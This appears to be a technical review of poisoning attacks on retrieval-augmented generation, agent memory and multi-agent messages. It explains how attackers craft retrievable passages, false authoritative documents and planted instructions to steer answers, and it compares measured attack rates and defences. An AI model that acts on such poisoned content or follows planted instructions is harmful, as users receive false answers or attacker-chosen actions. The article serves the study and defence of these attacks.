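# Poisoning tests for retrieval corpora, agent memory and messages between agents: types of attack and the influence left after a defence

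## What is a poisoning test, and what must it specify?

A large language model on its own answers from what it learned in training. Many systems also give the model text when it runs, such as documents fetched from a collection, notes saved in earlier sessions, or messages from other model-driven programs. In a poisoning attack, an outsider writes some of that text to change what the system does, without altering the model or the user's question. To test for this, a researcher plants text that an attacker could write, runs a set of queries, and counts how often the attack achieves its goal.

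The following invented example applies to all three kinds of text. The residents of a block of flats share an assistant, and one of them asks it which number to ring when the boiler fails. The right answer is the number of the building's contractor, but a rival plumber wants the assistant to give out his instead.

### Corpus, memory and messages

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Facebook AI Research introduced in 2020, a model answers each query using documents fetched for that query. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The operator splits the corpus into chunks, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have nearby vectors. When a query arrives, the system turns it into a vector too. The retriever scores every chunk against the query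 and selects the k best (the top-k), sometimes after a finer re-ranking. The model then generates an answer from the question and these chunks.

In the notation of Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, an early and much-used attack on such systems, the score of text $T_i$ for question $Q$ is

$$S(Q,T_i) = \mathrm{Sim}(f_Q(Q), f_T(T_i)),$$

where $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders for questions and texts, and Sim is a similarity measure such as the cosine. Nothing in this formula measures truth. A false page about boiler repairs is as relevant to a boiler question as a true one, and that is most of the reason why poisoning works. In the example, the plumber edits the residents' wiki from which the assistant draws its documents.

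Long-term memory lets an agent (a model that carries out tasks over several steps, often with tools) keep information from one session to the next. The agent picks out something worth keeping, usually summarises or rewrites it, and stores it as a note. A later query retrieves the note by much the same kind of scoring as in RAG. Here the plumber needs no access to the wiki. He posts on a neighbourhood forum that the building has changed contractors, and the assistant comes across the thread while doing something else and saves a note. Weeks later, when a resident asks for help with a failed boiler, the assistant may retrieve that note. *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark for persistent memory threats that shares its name with another work, includes this gap in its definition by requiring that the poison enter in one turn and the harm occur in another.

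In a multi-agent system, several agents split a job and send each other their results. The messages that one agent receives from another are its peer channel. Suppose one agent looks up contractors and a second books the visits. Even if the booking agent has no access to the wiki or the forum, the plumber's number still reaches it in a message from the first agent. Poison can also pass from one channel to another. *MemPoison* counts messages between agents, user input and tool outputs among the routes by which poison gets into memory.

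### Three stages, and a rate for each

In every channel a poisoned item has to get through three stages before it does any damage.

| Channel | Entry | Retrieval or delivery | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | The index contains the edited wiki page | The page ranks in the top k for the boiler question | The answer gives the rival's number |
| Memory | The saved note still holds the number after summarising | The note comes back for the later question | The answer gives the rival's number |
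| Peer channel | The lookup agent takes up the false number | Its message carries the number to the booking agent | The booking agent calls the rival |

An attack can succeed at one stage and fail at the next. Zou and colleagues assume that the malicious text has entered the corpus and derive a condition for each of the other two stages. The retriever must return the text, and the model must give the attacker's answer when that text is its context. One of their baselines planted only copies of the question. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the retriever returned all of the copies, but the model gave the attacker's answer in only 3% of cases. Another baseline used text optimised to steer the model with no regard to retrieval. The retriever returned none of it, and the attack succeeded in 2% of cases. Those 2024 results are for PaLM 2, a model several generations old,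 but the gap between retrieval and use has not closed since. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested memory attacks mainly on agents running GPT-5.4. For one older attack, adapted to the paper's setting, a poisoned memory was retrieved in 87.6% of cases, but the agent acted on it in only 48.2%. In *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), which plants a fake news article to shift the forecasts of language-model systems, the limit on the attack is whether the system retrieves the article.

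So what counts as success? The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of tested cases in which the attacker's goal comes about, under a stated scoring rule. For $M$ target questions, each with an attacker-chosen answer $R_i$,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{I}(\text{answer to } Q_i \text{ counts as } R_i),$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Not everyone draws the line at the answer. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, define a poisoning attack as successful once the retriever returns at least one poisoned document. By that definition the copied questions above are a perfect attack.

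The stage rates multiply to the end-to-end rate only if each one is conditional on the stage before. Take invented numbers for the forum post. In 200 trial runs, the assistant saves a note containing the false number 160 times, an entry rate of 80%. Of those 160 notes, 120 come back for the boiler question (75%). Of those 120, the assistant gives out the plumber's number in 60 (50%). Then

$$0.80 \times 0.75 \times 0.50 = 0.30,$$

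which matches the direct count of 60 in 200.

Published rates for each stage of an attack often aren't a share of the cases that passed the previous stage, so multiplying them doesn't give the end-to-end rate. For their own attack, Zang and colleagues report average rates of 76.1% for writing, 94.2% for retrieval and 73.4% for use. The product is about 53%, but the end-to-end rate they measured is 73.4%, because the rate for use already covers the whole pipeline. The retrieval rate also counts any memory derived from the poison, even if the harmful part was lost when the memory was written.

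The stages are also not independent. Zang and colleagues found that, across four earlier attacks, rewording the poison to make it easier to retrieve cut the share that survived the writing stage from 59.4% to 47.3%. An attack that looks strong when each stage is tested separately can therefore do much worse when the stages are tested together.

Counting by stage matters most when the total is zero, because a withheld answer also counts as a failed attack. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tests a defended system that answers questions about building rules, and several configurations reach an ASR of zero. The paper reports two mechanisms behind that figure. A check on where documents came from kept all 360 injected documents out of the model's context. A later check withheld the generated answers for 76% of queries,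 and also for 73% of the clean records.

### Fixing the attacker and the count

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a RAG poisoning attacker as an outsider with black-box knowledge and write access to the corpus, who targets the integrity of the answers and whose attack has a persistent effect. This is a good start, but a test must specify each term in more detail before its success rate means much.

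The assumption about write access affects the results most. *MEMSAD* (2026), on detecting poisoned memories, ranks attackers by what they need: direct write access to the store, the ability to send the agent queries, or a single interaction. The attacker in Zang and colleagues has less access than any of these, and only publishes text and waits for an agent to find it. Assuming direct write access sets the entry rate to 100%, and it can also inflate the retrieval rate. The retriever returned the poison of the four earlier attacks 93.1% of the time when the researchers placed it straight into the store, but 77.9% of the time when the agent's own memory writer processed it first.

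The attacker's knowledge is usually labelled black-box or white-box, but neither label is precise enough alone. Arzanipour and colleagues define a black-box attacker as one who can query the system and see its outputs but not its parameters, and a white-box attacker as one who can see some or all of the internals. They treat knowledge of the documents or the training data separately. Zou and colleagues' black-box attacker cannot query the retriever or the model, and their white-box attacker sees only the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when the operator uses a public retriever. Two "black-box" results can therefore involve quite different attackers, so a test should state which components the attacker can inspect, which ones he can query, and whether he knows the exact question in advance.

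The poison budget is the number of poisoned items the attacker may place, per query or in total. Zou and colleagues allowed five texts per target question in a corpus of 2,681,468, or about two in a million. Because the retriever passed only five texts to the model, the poison could fill the entire context, and in their main experiments it nearly did. The share of the top-k that the poison can fill is therefore more informative for judging an attack than its share of the corpus.

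The goal determines what the tester counts. The plumber may want a chosen answer (his number). He may be content if the assistant refuses to answer boiler questions; a document that causes this is a blocker document, and the attack is jamming. He may only want to misdirect retrieval, so that his page turns up for questions it has no bearing on. Or he may want the planted behaviour only on a trigger, some feature of the query, while every other query gets normal treatment. (RAG Security Bench, a test suite covering 13 types of poisoning, groups them as targeted, denial-of-service and triggered denial-of-service attacks.)

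The goal also has a scope, which is the range of queries the attack is meant to affect. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks on a fixed set of queries known beforehand from attacks on a whole family of future queries, such as anything a resident might ask about heating. Of the 64 attack papers it covers, 31 study attacks on a family of queries, but 14 of the 15 evaluation studies mainly use fixed queries or instances. A low ASR on a fixed list is weak evidence that the ASR would be low across the whole family.

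A poisoning test must also specify how answers are scored. Zou and colleagues count an answer as target-positive, meaning that it gives the attacker's answer, if the attacker's string appears anywhere in it. This rule is simple and repeatable, but it also counts answers that mention the string only to warn against it. String matching mostly agreed with the researchers' checks by hand, but for GPT-4 in the black-box setting the rate was 97% by string matching and 92% by human judgement. Sampling error is of a similar size. With 100 target questions, the usual 95% interval around 97% runs from about 92% to 99%, so a difference of two or three points is weak evidence that one attack works better than another. Where the attacker's goal is an action or a recommendation rather than a short string, testers often use a language model as the judge, and the judge's accuracy then needs checking too.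 Zang and colleagues had three people label 800 records, and their automatic judge agreed with the majority label in 93–95% of cases.

Last, a test needs a clean baseline, which runs the same queries without the poison and scores them by the same rule. This baseline should measure how often the attacker's goal occurs without an attack. Accuracy on clean questions does not measure this. On Natural Questions, the unpoisoned system of Zou and colleagues answered 70% of the target questions correctly, so a wrong answer on the other 30% is not evidence of an attack. In the memory experiments of Zang and colleagues, the attacker's goal occurred at a rate of 0.35% without the poison and 73.4% under attack, so practically all of the latter is due to the poison. For vaguer goals, such as recommending a particular brand, the baseline could easily be much higher. A test of a defence also needs a clean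 baseline with the defence on, which is why *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compares clean and poisoned runs both with and without the defence.

Xu and colleagues recommend that every report also state whether the attacker knew the defence, how much the defence reduced usefulness and added delay, and how uncertain the figures are. They warn against ranking headline numbers from studies that differ on these points, and I expect most comparisons of ASR across papers to fail that standard.

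### False content, planted instructions and training data

The plumber's wiki edit contains a false statement but no commands. The model answers from the documents, as its operator intended, but the documents are wrong. In prompt injection, the planted text gives the model instructions, and the attack works if the model follows them instead of treating them as material to read. A filter that looks for instructions will therefore miss an ordinary sentence with a wrong phone number, and fact-checking does little against a command that makes no factual claim.

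*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, lists data poisoning and indirect prompt injection (injection through outside content) as separate attacks, though both appear under damage to integrity and under damage to availability. Mu and colleagues also separate poisoning from "indirect attacks", which use external data to carry an injection.

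In practice, planted instructions and false content reach the model by the same route, since both must enter the corpus and rank among the top-k results. Zou and colleagues compared planted instructions with their own attack, which plants false content. On Natural Questions, the instructions had an attack success rate of 62%, against 97% for false content. The gap was smaller on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several documents, at 93% against 99%; the retriever had returned far more of the instructions there. Xu and colleagues classify attacks by where the attacker first acts, so they count commands planted in the corpus as knowledge poisoning. In agent memory, a single entry can be both false content and an instruction. For example, a false note that the residents prefer a certain plumber works as an instruction when the agent later plans a repair.

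Training-data poisoning is less closely related to the attacks in this report. The attacker alters the examples a model learns from, which changes the model's parameters, so deleting the bad examples after training does not undo the effect. Deleting a poisoned page from a corpus does remove the source, although notes and messages derived from it may remain. Zou and colleagues point out that attacks on training are hard to mount when the operator gets the model or retriever from a large company. The two kinds of poisoning overlap when the attacker targets the retriever, which is itself a trained model. Some attacks tamper with its fine-tuning so that a trigger in the query makes it retrieve passages planted in the corpus. The attacker then needs access to both the training data and the corpus, and a test of the attack must grant and report both.

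## How can one passage be retrieved for many queries?

The retriever returns the plumber's edited wiki page for questions about the boiler because that is the page's topic. It probably won't ever return the page to a resident asking about a leaking radiator. Covering every question with a separate page would take a great many pages, and each one would give the operator another chance to notice. In adversarial passage injection, the attacker instead creates a few passages that the retriever returns for a wide range of queries, including ones he has never seen. He doesn't change the retriever, and in the basic form of the attack he only tries to get his passages into the top k, whatever the model then does with them.

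### Aiming at the middle of a group

Dense retrievers, which score by the similarity of vectors, often use the dot product as their measure. The attacker takes $n$ sample queries and looks for the text $a$ with the highest mean score over them:

$$\max_a \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_Q(Q_i)\cdot f_T(a) \;=\; \max_a \; \bar q\cdot f_T(a).$$

Here $\bar q$ is the mean of the query vectors. The two sides are equal because the dot product is linear, so the attacker has one target vector instead of $n$.

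Suppose vectors have only two coordinates and residents ask three questions, about a dead boiler (0.8, 0.6), a cold flat (1, 0) and a leaking radiator (0.8, −0.6). The mean query vector is about (0.87, 0). The corpus contains one honest page on boilers and one on radiators.

| Passage | Vector | Boiler | Cold flat | Radiator | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest boiler page | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
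| Honest radiator page | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Poisoned passage, length 1 | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Poisoned passage, length 2 | (2, 0) | 1.60 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.73 |

When its vector has length 1, the poisoned passage ranks first for the question about the cold flat and second, behind the honest page, for the questions about boilers and radiators. A retriever that returns the top two passages therefore includes it for all three questions. Doubling the length of its vector doubles its scores and moves it to first place for all three, because a dot product multiplies the lengths of the two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them. Cosine similarity ignores length, so under that measure the doubling would not change the scores.

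If the query vectors pointed in opposite directions, their mean would be close to zero and no passage could score well on average. Attackers therefore sort the queries into groups with similar vectors and write one passage for each group. A high average score doesn't guarantee a high rank for every query in the group, so the tests count ranks.

In practice the attacker chooses words, and the encoder turns them into a vector. He has to use the retriever's parameters to search for wording whose vector is in the right place. The result is usually gibberish with a few on-topic words.

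### The 2023 attack and its reproduction

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, introduced this attack on populations of queries. Earlier work had altered passages to change their rank for one query or a few. Their main test used the 2.7 million passages of Natural Questions. They grouped its training queries, built one passage of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each group, and tested these passages on 3,452 queries not used to build them. They counted an attack as successful if at least one poisoned passage appeared in the top 20 results.

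Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, reran the original code. The table gives the success rates on the unseen queries, with the 2023 figure first and the reproduced figure second.

| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% / 80.1% | 98.1% / 97.2% | 99.4% / 99.2% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on web search data | 0.5% / 48.4% | 52.5% / 84.0% | 80.9% / 96.0% |
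| ANCE | 1.0% / 1.0% | 14.7% / 14.3% | 34.3% / 34.5% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% / 0.0% | 3.8% / 1.3% | 18.8% / 7.0% |

Contriever, whose basic version learns without labelled pairs of questions and passages, fails almost completely. The other retrievers are more resistant when the attacker adds only a few poisoned passages. But with 500 poisoned passages, under 0.02% of the corpus, Zhong and colleagues got at least one into the top 20 for at least half of the queries on every retriever in the main test.

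The large disagreement is over the fine-tuned Contriever. Li and colleagues suspect that the 0.5% is a typo. But a single typo can't explain the whole difference, because their rates are higher at all three budgets, and on a second dataset, MS MARCO, they got 95.3% with 50 passages where the original paper reports 34.9%. This retriever is probably much easier to attack than the 2023 figures suggest.

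The passages also worked in corpora they were not built for. Zhong and colleagues took the 50 passages they had made for Contriever using questions from Natural Questions and added them to other collections. The success rate was 94.1% on finance questions, 97.2% on forum questions and 69.6% on debating arguments.

Vector length probably explains much of this reach. A very long vector scores well against any query vector that points roughly the same way, whatever the query's subject. On the debating collection, Li and colleagues measured an average length of 8.51 for poisoned passages against Contriever and 1.69 for ordinary ones. For Dragon+, a stronger retriever, the averages were 70.87 and 65.65, and the attack was much weaker. When Zhong and colleagues capped the length of all passage vectors at 1.75, the attack's success against Contriever fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, while retrieval accuracy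 on clean data dropped from 56.7% to 53.4%. They warn that the cap may do less against an attacker who targets a narrower set of queries and can therefore rely more on direction.

The passages also fail when the retriever changes. Zhong and colleagues found success rates below 0.5% when they moved passages between closely related retrievers, and zero between different families. BM25, which scores by shared words rather than vectors, never returned them. Li and colleagues likewise got 0.0% for most pairs of retrievers. The attacker therefore needs the parameters of the retriever that the operator runs. Every retriever in these two studies is a public model from 2023 or earlier.

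Knowing the queries matters less, at least against the weakest retrievers. Li and colleagues aimed passages at the centre of groups of documents instead of groups of queries. They poisoned two small collections with passages amounting to 0.01% of the corpus, or about one passage in the collection of 8,674 and six in the collection of 57,638. The poison reached the top 20 for over 80% of queries on both versions of Contriever but had little effect on DPR or Dragon+.

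An attacker may also target only queries about one subject, as the plumber does. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) attack all queries on a single concept with one, five or ten passages and count only appearances in the top 10 results. Part of their success comes from popular queries, but the attack also works when they keep only the 30% of each concept's queries that are most atypical in meaning.

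### Adding a goal for the answer

Retrieving a gibberish passage does not change what the model writes, because the passage contains no message, such as a phone number, for the model to repeat. Adding a message makes retrieval harder. When Zhong and colleagues forced each passage to begin with a fixed false sentence, the success rate on Contriever dropped from 84.2% to 11.7% with one passage and from 98.1% to 59.6% with ten. These figures measure only retrieval, not the model's output.

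Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) combine the two aims in *UniC-RAG*. One passage can't hold a separate false answer for every query, so they choose a goal that fits any query, such as inserting a link to the attacker's site, refusing to answer or issuing a harmful command. One part of each passage gets it retrieved, and another part, by default a planted instruction, pushes the model towards that goal. They also divide the queries into groups of about equal size, with one passage for each group, because standard clustering leaves a few groups too large for one passage to cover. In one test, two of these oversized groups held 54 queries in total, and their passages were retrieved for only 53.7% of them.

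The attack used 100 poisoned passages to target 500 queries in databases of 3.7 to 47.8 million texts. On average, the retriever returned at least one poisoned passage for 93.2% of queries, and the system met the attacker's goal for 81.2%. PoisonedRAG, which aims each text at one chosen question, stayed at or below 20% on three of the four datasets when it also used 100 texts.

The attack is less general than the word "universal" suggests, because it uses one passage for every five queries and the attacker knows those queries in advance. Geng and colleagues describe unseen queries as a harder case, but they report results only for the known queries and paraphrases of them. With paraphrases and a top-5 context, the success rate barely changed on HotpotQA and fell from 73.2% to 53.4% on MS MARCO.

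The gap between retrieval and use is widest in Geng and colleagues' comparison with the 2023 attack. On HotpotQA, the retriever returned the older passages for 99.0% of queries, but the attacker's link appeared in 0.0% of answers. When they added the planted instruction to the same kind of passage, the retrieval rate was 98.0% and the attack's success rate was 81.4%.

The gap between retrieval and attack success also varies when the passages contain everything the attack needs. For the same link goal on HotpotQA, retrieval stayed at 99.6% whichever model wrote the answer, but with 20 passages in the context the attack succeeded in 92.2% of cases on Llama 3 8B, 76.0% on GPT-4o and 54.8% on Llama 2 13B. With five passages, it succeeded in 83.8% of cases on GPT-4o, so the extra passages, most of them presumably clean, seem to have helped the model resist the attack a little. The gap depends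 on the attack's goal as well. For one destructive command, the retrieval rate was 87.6% and the success rate was 45.6%.

When the output an attacker wants almost never appears without the poison, as with an invented web address, the attack success rate cannot exceed the retrieval rate, but the retrieval rate alone can't predict how much lower it will be. The older passages may still do harm despite the 0.0%, because every gibberish passage in the top 5 displaces a document that might have held the right answer. To detect that harm, a tester would have to compare the share of correct answers with and without the poison rather than count links.

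### Chunking and reranking

Many deployed systems include steps that these tests leave out. They split documents into chunks, then use a reranker, a second model that reads the query and each candidate together and picks the few chunks that the main model will see. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three earlier attacks that target chosen questions, including PoisonedRAG, with and without these steps. The attacks succeeded in 84–96% of cases with only a retriever, depending on the dataset and the model, and in 12–37% with chunking and reranking added.

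Part of the loss comes from splitting the poisoned document into chunks. Nie and colleagues measure the share of the retrieval signal that survives by dividing the score of the document's best chunk by the score of the whole document. The median was only 0.30–0.34 for the three attacks with 128-character chunks, and about 0.7 with 512-character chunks. The reranker causes another part of the loss, because it gives higher scores to passages that read coherently and answer the question, and text tuned only for vector similarity often does neither.

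An attacker who plans for both stages can recover most of the lost success rate. The attack that Nie and colleagues designed for the full pipeline succeeded there in 89–96% of cases, while a version tuned for retrieval alone succeeded in 14.2% on Natural Questions with GPT-4o. They call agreement with the reranker the most important ingredient, but in their ablation the success rate fell further without the coherence term (to 43.4%) than without the reranker term (to 55.8%). The older attacks scored low because they fit the pipeline badly, so an operator shouldn't treat chunking and reranking as a defence.

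In this study's retriever-only test of PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions with GPT-4o, the attack succeeded in 88.2% of cases and the correct answer appeared in 32.6%. If both rates cover the same questions, at least a fifth of the responses counted as both correct and successfully attacked, so the scores need careful interpretation.

This experiment did not include passages built for many queries. The 2023 passages are 50 tokens long, so they would probably stay whole in 512-character chunks but be split by 128-character ones. A reranker should be a bigger obstacle, and few would probably get through, because gibberish doesn't answer any question. UniC-RAG's passages contain a readable instruction to show a link, but that doesn't answer the query either. Geng and colleagues report no test with a reranker, so their 81.2% applies to a simpler pipeline than many operators use.

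### What mattered across 432 configurations

*Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) held the attack fixed and varied the system. The researchers tested all 432 combinations of two datasets, three retrievers, three values of k, two chunk sizes, two chunk overlaps, two generating models and three arrangements of clean and poisoned databases. The poison for each question was a false encyclopedia-style paragraph that repeated the question's wording. They then used a linear regression to estimate how much each choice shifted the results. The table lists the five largest effects on each outcome, in percentage points, relative to a system with BM25, HotpotQA, k = 2, Llama 4 Scout and a single poisoned database.

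| Poison appears in the top k | Answer gives the attacker's claim |
|---|---|
| Graph-based retriever: −17.0 | gpt-oss-120b as the model: +16.9 |
| MS MARCO as the dataset: −10.3 | Graph-based retriever: −14.3 |
| k = 5: +9.2 | Dense retriever: −7.3 |
| k = 3: +4.2 | Second database also poisoned: +6.2 |
| Dense retriever: −4.0 | Second database added: −4.4 |

BM25 was the most exposed retriever here, though it had been immune to the 2023 passages. It scores passages by the words they share with the query, so it ranks poison that repeats the question highly. The gibberish passages of the 2023 attack exploit the geometry of one encoder's embedding space, which BM25 doesn't use. A ranking of retrievers by safety therefore holds only for the kind of poison tested.

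These are average effects, and some depend heavily on each other. The strongest interaction for attack success was between dataset and retriever; the graph-based and dense retrievers helped much more on MS MARCO than on HotpotQA. Pereira and colleagues found that chunk size made no consistent difference, which doesn't contradict Nie and colleagues. They compared 512 with 768 tokens, and even 512 tokens is several times longer than 512 characters. Pereira and colleagues tested no reranker and used only 100 matched pairs of questions.

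The generating model had the largest effect on the answers, although it has no influence on what the retriever returns. Pereira and colleagues sorted the answers into attacker's claim, correct answer and abstention. With gpt-oss-120b in place of Llama 4 Scout, attack success rose by 16.9 points, while correct answers fell by 8.8 points and abstentions by 8.0. About half of the added attack successes thus replaced correct answers, and the other half replaced abstentions.

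## How does a poisoned document fix the answer to a chosen question?

If the plumber cares only about the boiler question, he can write a page for that question and put his phone number in it. The page doesn't need to turn up for every query. PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues released in 2024 and presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, set the pattern for this kind of attack and for many of the tests that followed.

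### Two conditions and a passage in two parts

Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the corpus, $\Gamma$ the attacker's texts, and $\mathcal{E}(Q;\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)$ the k texts that the retriever returns for question $Q$. The attacker wants the model to give his answer $R$ from those k texts:

$$\mathrm{LLM}(Q;\,\mathcal{E}(Q;\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)) = R.$$

He can't optimise this directly, because he sees neither the corpus nor the inside of the model. Zou and colleagues therefore replace it with the two conditions already described, one for retrieval and one for generation. For each poisoned text $P$ they are:

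$$\text{retrieval: } P \in \mathcal{E}(Q;\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma), \qquad \text{generation: } \mathrm{LLM}(Q;\{P\}) = R.$$

Zou and colleagues call both conditions necessary, but the generation condition is more of a useful approximation. It covers the case where the poisoned text is alone in the context, which attackers can test in advance on their own model. A text that passes this test can still fail when the context also contains texts that give the right answer.

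Meeting one condition can also make the other harder to meet. No text is more similar to a question than the question itself, which contains no answer. A fluent false paragraph contains the answer but may rank below unpoisoned pages on the same subject. PoisonedRAG therefore joins two parts, $P = S \oplus I$, where $\oplus$ means concatenation. $I$ is a short paragraph, written by a language model, that supports the false answer. $S$ is meant to get the whole text retrieved. In the black-box version, $S$ is an exact copy of the question, which also makes the poisoned text unrealistically easy to detect. In the white-box version, the attacker tunes $S$ against the retriever's parameters.

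On Natural Questions, the false paragraphs without $S$ filled 48% of the retrieved places, and the attack succeeded in 69% of cases. Putting the question in front as $S$ raised these figures to 96% and 97%. On HotpotQA, the attack succeeded about as often without $S$ (100%) as with it (99%), because the retriever returned nearly all the false paragraphs anyway. The retrieval part therefore matters mainly where other passages compete closely with the false paragraph for a place in the top k. Access to the retriever's parameters added little in either case.

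### Five passages per question

Zou and colleagues chose 100 questions from each of three datasets, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each, and planted five texts per question, enough to fill the context. These are the black-box success rates:

| Corpus | Texts | PaLM 2 | Range over eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 97% | 88–97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99% | 93–99% |
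| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 91% | 89–96% |

The eight models were PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, so these figures describe older models. The size of the corpus gave no visible protection. The attack succeeded in 94–100% of cases in a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, presumably because the poisoned text only has to outrank the few passages on its own subject.

Zou and colleagues also asked 1,000 questions that the attack did not target. The retriever returned a poisoned text for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. An operator who tracked only the system's overall accuracy would be unlikely to notice such an attack.

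How many of the five places does the attacker need? When Zou and colleagues planted fewer than five texts, the success rate fell. Planting more than five brought no further gain, since the context was already full. When they raised k above five instead, honest texts filled the extra places and the rate fell again, though on HotpotQA it was still 41% at k = 50. They also fixed the number of poisoned texts among the five that the model saw, with these results:

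| Poisoned texts out of five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Much of PoisonedRAG's success thus comes from using several poisoned texts. A single poisoned text still works about half the time, which is more than one might expect when it is only one of five retrieved texts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used a model to count the relevant texts among the top five for 50 unpoisoned Natural Questions queries, and found fewer than three for most queries. A single poisoned text therefore often competes with only one or two passages that give the right answer, along with some that don't address the question.

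### Making one document enough

An attacker who can edit one page may be unable to plant five, and five similar texts are easier to notice than one. Several groups have therefore designed attacks that use one document per question. *ToxicRAG* (2026) is among the latest. The three attacks below get their document retrieved about as reliably as PoisonedRAG does, but they use different means to get the model to favour it over other documents.

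*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AuthChain, an attack in which the poisoned document covers every entity in the question and the relations between them. It therefore answers the whole question, where honest passages may each answer only a part. To appear authoritative, the document also attributes the false answer to a suitable institution and gives it a recent date. Averaged over six models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-V3, AuthChain's success rate was 78% on Natural Questions, 87% on HotpotQA and 82% on MS MARCO, compared with 56%, 60% and 45% for PoisonedRAG with one text. The retriever returned PoisonedRAG's text slightly more often, so AuthChain's advantage comes from what the model does with the document.

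In CorruptRAG, an attack by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker admits that many sources give the correct answer but claims that they are outdated and that newer data supports the false one. On four GPT models, the two versions of the attack succeeded in 84–98% of cases, compared with 52–83% for black-box PoisonedRAG with one poisoned text.

*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) confronts the right answer most directly. Its poisoned document names the right answer, rejects it, and explains how earlier sources came to make the supposed mistake. The explicit denial makes the attack more successful, even though mentioning the right answer might prompt the model to give it. Zou and colleagues had traced some of PoisonedRAG's failures to poisoned texts that happened to contain the right answer. Averaged over four models, removing DenialRAG's denial cut the success rate from 79% to 59% on Natural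 Questions, from 77% to 64% on HotpotQA and from 70% to 52% on MS MARCO. Keeping the story of a correction but leaving out the right answer also weakened the attack, by 7 to 12 points.

Zhurekbay and colleagues ran all these attacks on the same questions, and the older ones succeeded far less often than originally reported. On GPT-4o, AuthChain's success rate on the three datasets was 81–88% in the tests by Chang and colleagues but 38–67% in the rerun. The version of CorruptRAG they reran scored 85–89% in its original paper and 36–57% in the rerun.

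The choice of questions may explain some of this gap, because Zhurekbay and colleagues kept only those that the unpoisoned system answered correctly. They also produced new poisoned texts, and those for other teams' attacks may be weaker than the originals. Differences in scoring probably explain little of the CorruptRAG gap, because Zhang and colleagues found that string matching and a judging model differed by only three points for that attack. A success rate from an attack's own paper is best read as what its designers could achieve, and the rerun is a better guide to how the attacks compare.

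### Results with defences on

Chang and colleagues tested AuthChain against two defences. InstructRAG has the model reason about which documents support an answer, and AstuteRAG has it reconcile the documents with its own knowledge. Averaged over models and datasets, AuthChain's success rate fell from 82% to 42% with InstructRAG and to 33% with AstuteRAG. The success rate of one-text PoisonedRAG fell from 54% to 31% with InstructRAG and to 11% with AstuteRAG. Despite its lower success rate, AuthChain still made answers less accurate. With AstuteRAG on GPT-4o, the share of HotpotQA answers that contained the right answer fell from 79% without poison to 52% with AuthChain.

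Zhang and colleagues tried to outnumber the poisoned texts by adding five honest texts per question, each supporting the right answer, and raising k, the number of texts retrieved, to ten. The success rate of PoisonedRAG with one poisoned text per question fell from 69–83% to 1–17%, depending on the dataset, while CorruptRAG's stayed at 72–81%. A filter for explicit instructions caught 83–96% of prompt injections but at most 10% of CorruptRAG's texts, which contain claims but no commands.

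Zhurekbay and colleagues also made the widest comparison of defences, testing five on six models. The table shows success rates averaged over the models and the three datasets.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG, one text | AuthChain | CorruptRAG | DenialRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 67% | 74% | 76% |
| Rewording the query before retrieval | 49% | 64% | 71% | 67% |
| TrustRAG: filtering out inconsistent passages | 50% | 44% | 61% | 44% |
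| InstructRAG: sceptical instructions | 30% | 40% | 42% | 47% |
| AstuteRAG: reconciling with the model's knowledge | 31% | 40% | 39% | 47% |
| RobustRAG: separate answers, then a vote | 19% | 19% | 20% | 18% |

Rewording the query does little to stop the attack, because a document about the boiler question is still relevant however a resident phrases it. RobustRAG works best. It splits the passages into groups, gets an answer from each and combines the answers, so one poisoned document can affect only one group's answer. It would be less effective against an attacker with several documents, which could affect several groups.

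RobustRAG's remaining 18–20% is almost the same for four attacks of very different strength, which suggests that the poison doesn't cause all of it. Short wrong answers can match a response by accident, as when the attacker's target answer "no" appears inside "I do not know". Zhurekbay and colleagues don't report a baseline with the defence on and no poison, so the size of this accidental share is unknown. They also don't report how often the defended system still gives the right answer, so the table doesn't show how much each defence reduces accuracy.

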